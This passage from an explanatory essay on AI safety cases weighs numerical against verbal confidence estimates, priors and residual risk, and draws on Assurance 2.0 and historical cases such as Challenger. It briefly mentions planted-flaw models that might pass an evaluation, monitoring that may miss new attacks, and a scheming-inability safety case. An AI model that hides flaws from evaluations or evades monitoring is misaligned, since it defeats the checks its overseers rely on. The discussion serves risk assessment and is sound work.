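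Someone other than the developer should also record a judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that evaluators finish with a "sentencing statement", in which they describe how they understand the system, what they think of the safety case, and whether they would deploy the system. In Barrett and colleagues' template, evaluators also state which doubts they explored and what evidence could prove their judgement wrong. For the programming assistant, this evidence might be a new type of planted-flaw model that passes the evaluation.

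### Are the numbers worth having?

Many safety engineers would object to the numbers in the model statement. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who work with safety cases and similar arguments. According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively, one viewed them positively, and five had no clear opinion. Some doubted that anyone could reduce qualitative evidence to a single number, or that the results would be trustworthy. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another, and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

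There is good evidence for this scepticism. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 published methods for quantifying confidence and, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, showed that all could give implausible results. In one example, a system counted as safe if its designers had eliminated every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence that the list was complete from 85% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. A reader who saw only the final figure would not have noticed that the argument no longer supported the safety claim.

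The formula for residual risk is sounder than that method, but it can mislead in the same way if the inputs are poor. A figure like 3.4% looks like a measurement, although the 10% prior behind it is an average of opinions. A developer can also easily choose a prior that gives the answer it wants. With the same evaluation results, a prior of 3.1% or less would bring the programming assistant's risk within the 1% limit. A company that wanted to release the model could find experts to defend a prior of 3%, which nobody could prove wrong.

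Bloomfield and Rushby object to scoring confidence in a safety case before checking that its argument is sound. In Assurance 2.0, their method for building and checking safety cases, the developer first looks for defeaters and resolves them, then checks that each step of the argument is sound, and only then scores confidence. Scoring too early can hide a fatal weakness. If an argument has 19 parts at 99% confidence and one at 10%, the average is still 94.6%. An assessor who checked for soundness first would reject the weak part and stop. Assurance 2.0 treats a claim affected by a defeater, and every claim that depends on that claim, as unsupported until somebody resolves the defeater or shows that its risk is small enough to accept.

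This order is right when developers can resolve their doubts, but some doubts about AI models may stay open for years. Barrett and colleagues encountered one in the cyberattack example, where the safety case relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack. Nobody can be sure that monitoring will detect an attack nobody has imagined. The developer would have to assess the risk of that doubt before accepting it, and can't do so convincingly without knowing what the attack would be. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on showing that society or the developer could recover. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves warn that finding reasons for safety after a system has been built may be infeasible for machine learning, because these systems lack the kind of design that could supply them.

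A safety case that leaves out the numbers still has these difficulties. A developer that releases a model because "risk is low" has also judged how likely the model was to be unsafe before the evaluation and how often the evaluation misses unsafe models, but readers can't see those judgements. The developer could describe the risk as low to suit itself, just as it could pick a convenient prior. If it publishes a prior of 3%, critics can at least ask where the figure came from and recalculate the risk with 10%.

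Both words and numbers can mislead people about risk. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the American decision to back the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Officials had been told that the plan had a "fair chance", a phrase that people interpreted differently. Numbers would have helped in that case. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had stated in words their serious concerns about how its seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. The managers needed to give more weight to the engineers' unresolved doubt.

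Reporting ranges and break-even values partly addresses the complaint about false precision. The programming assistant's developer does not have to defend a prior of exactly 10%, because any prior above 3.1% leads to the same decision.

A safety case could also describe the residual risk in words with defined meanings. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) proposes a language in which assessors express confidence with fuzzy sets, which give vague words a numerical meaning. For instance, a company might decide that "low" fits a residual risk of 1% completely, 3% partly and 10% not at all. Readers could then check whether the company uses the word consistently. The approach suits experts who think in words, but their judgements are still just as subjective, and a company could still define "low" too generously.

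The two sides are closer than their debate suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby now recommend numerical confidence in addition to checking soundness and challenging the argument, mainly to compare arguments and see where more work would help. Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers hard to obtain but thought that trying to produce them improved the safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which uses Assurance 2.0, leaves point estimates out of its main text but still asks developers for numbers.

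Both sides could therefore accept a statement that lists the open doubts first, gives counts where they exist and ranges for everything else, and makes each result conditional on its inputs. Neither side needs a single confidence score for the whole safety case. Barrett and colleagues think the most realistic goal may be for developers and regulators to share a detailed understanding of the risks, and a conditional statement would show them which inputs they disagree about.

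They may still disagree about whether to publish a number while a serious doubt remains. The developer of the programming assistant can publish both 3.4% and 4.9% and state the assumption that makes them differ. If it waited to resolve every doubt, readers might get no estimate, and its staff would be under pressure to declare doubts resolved when they were not.
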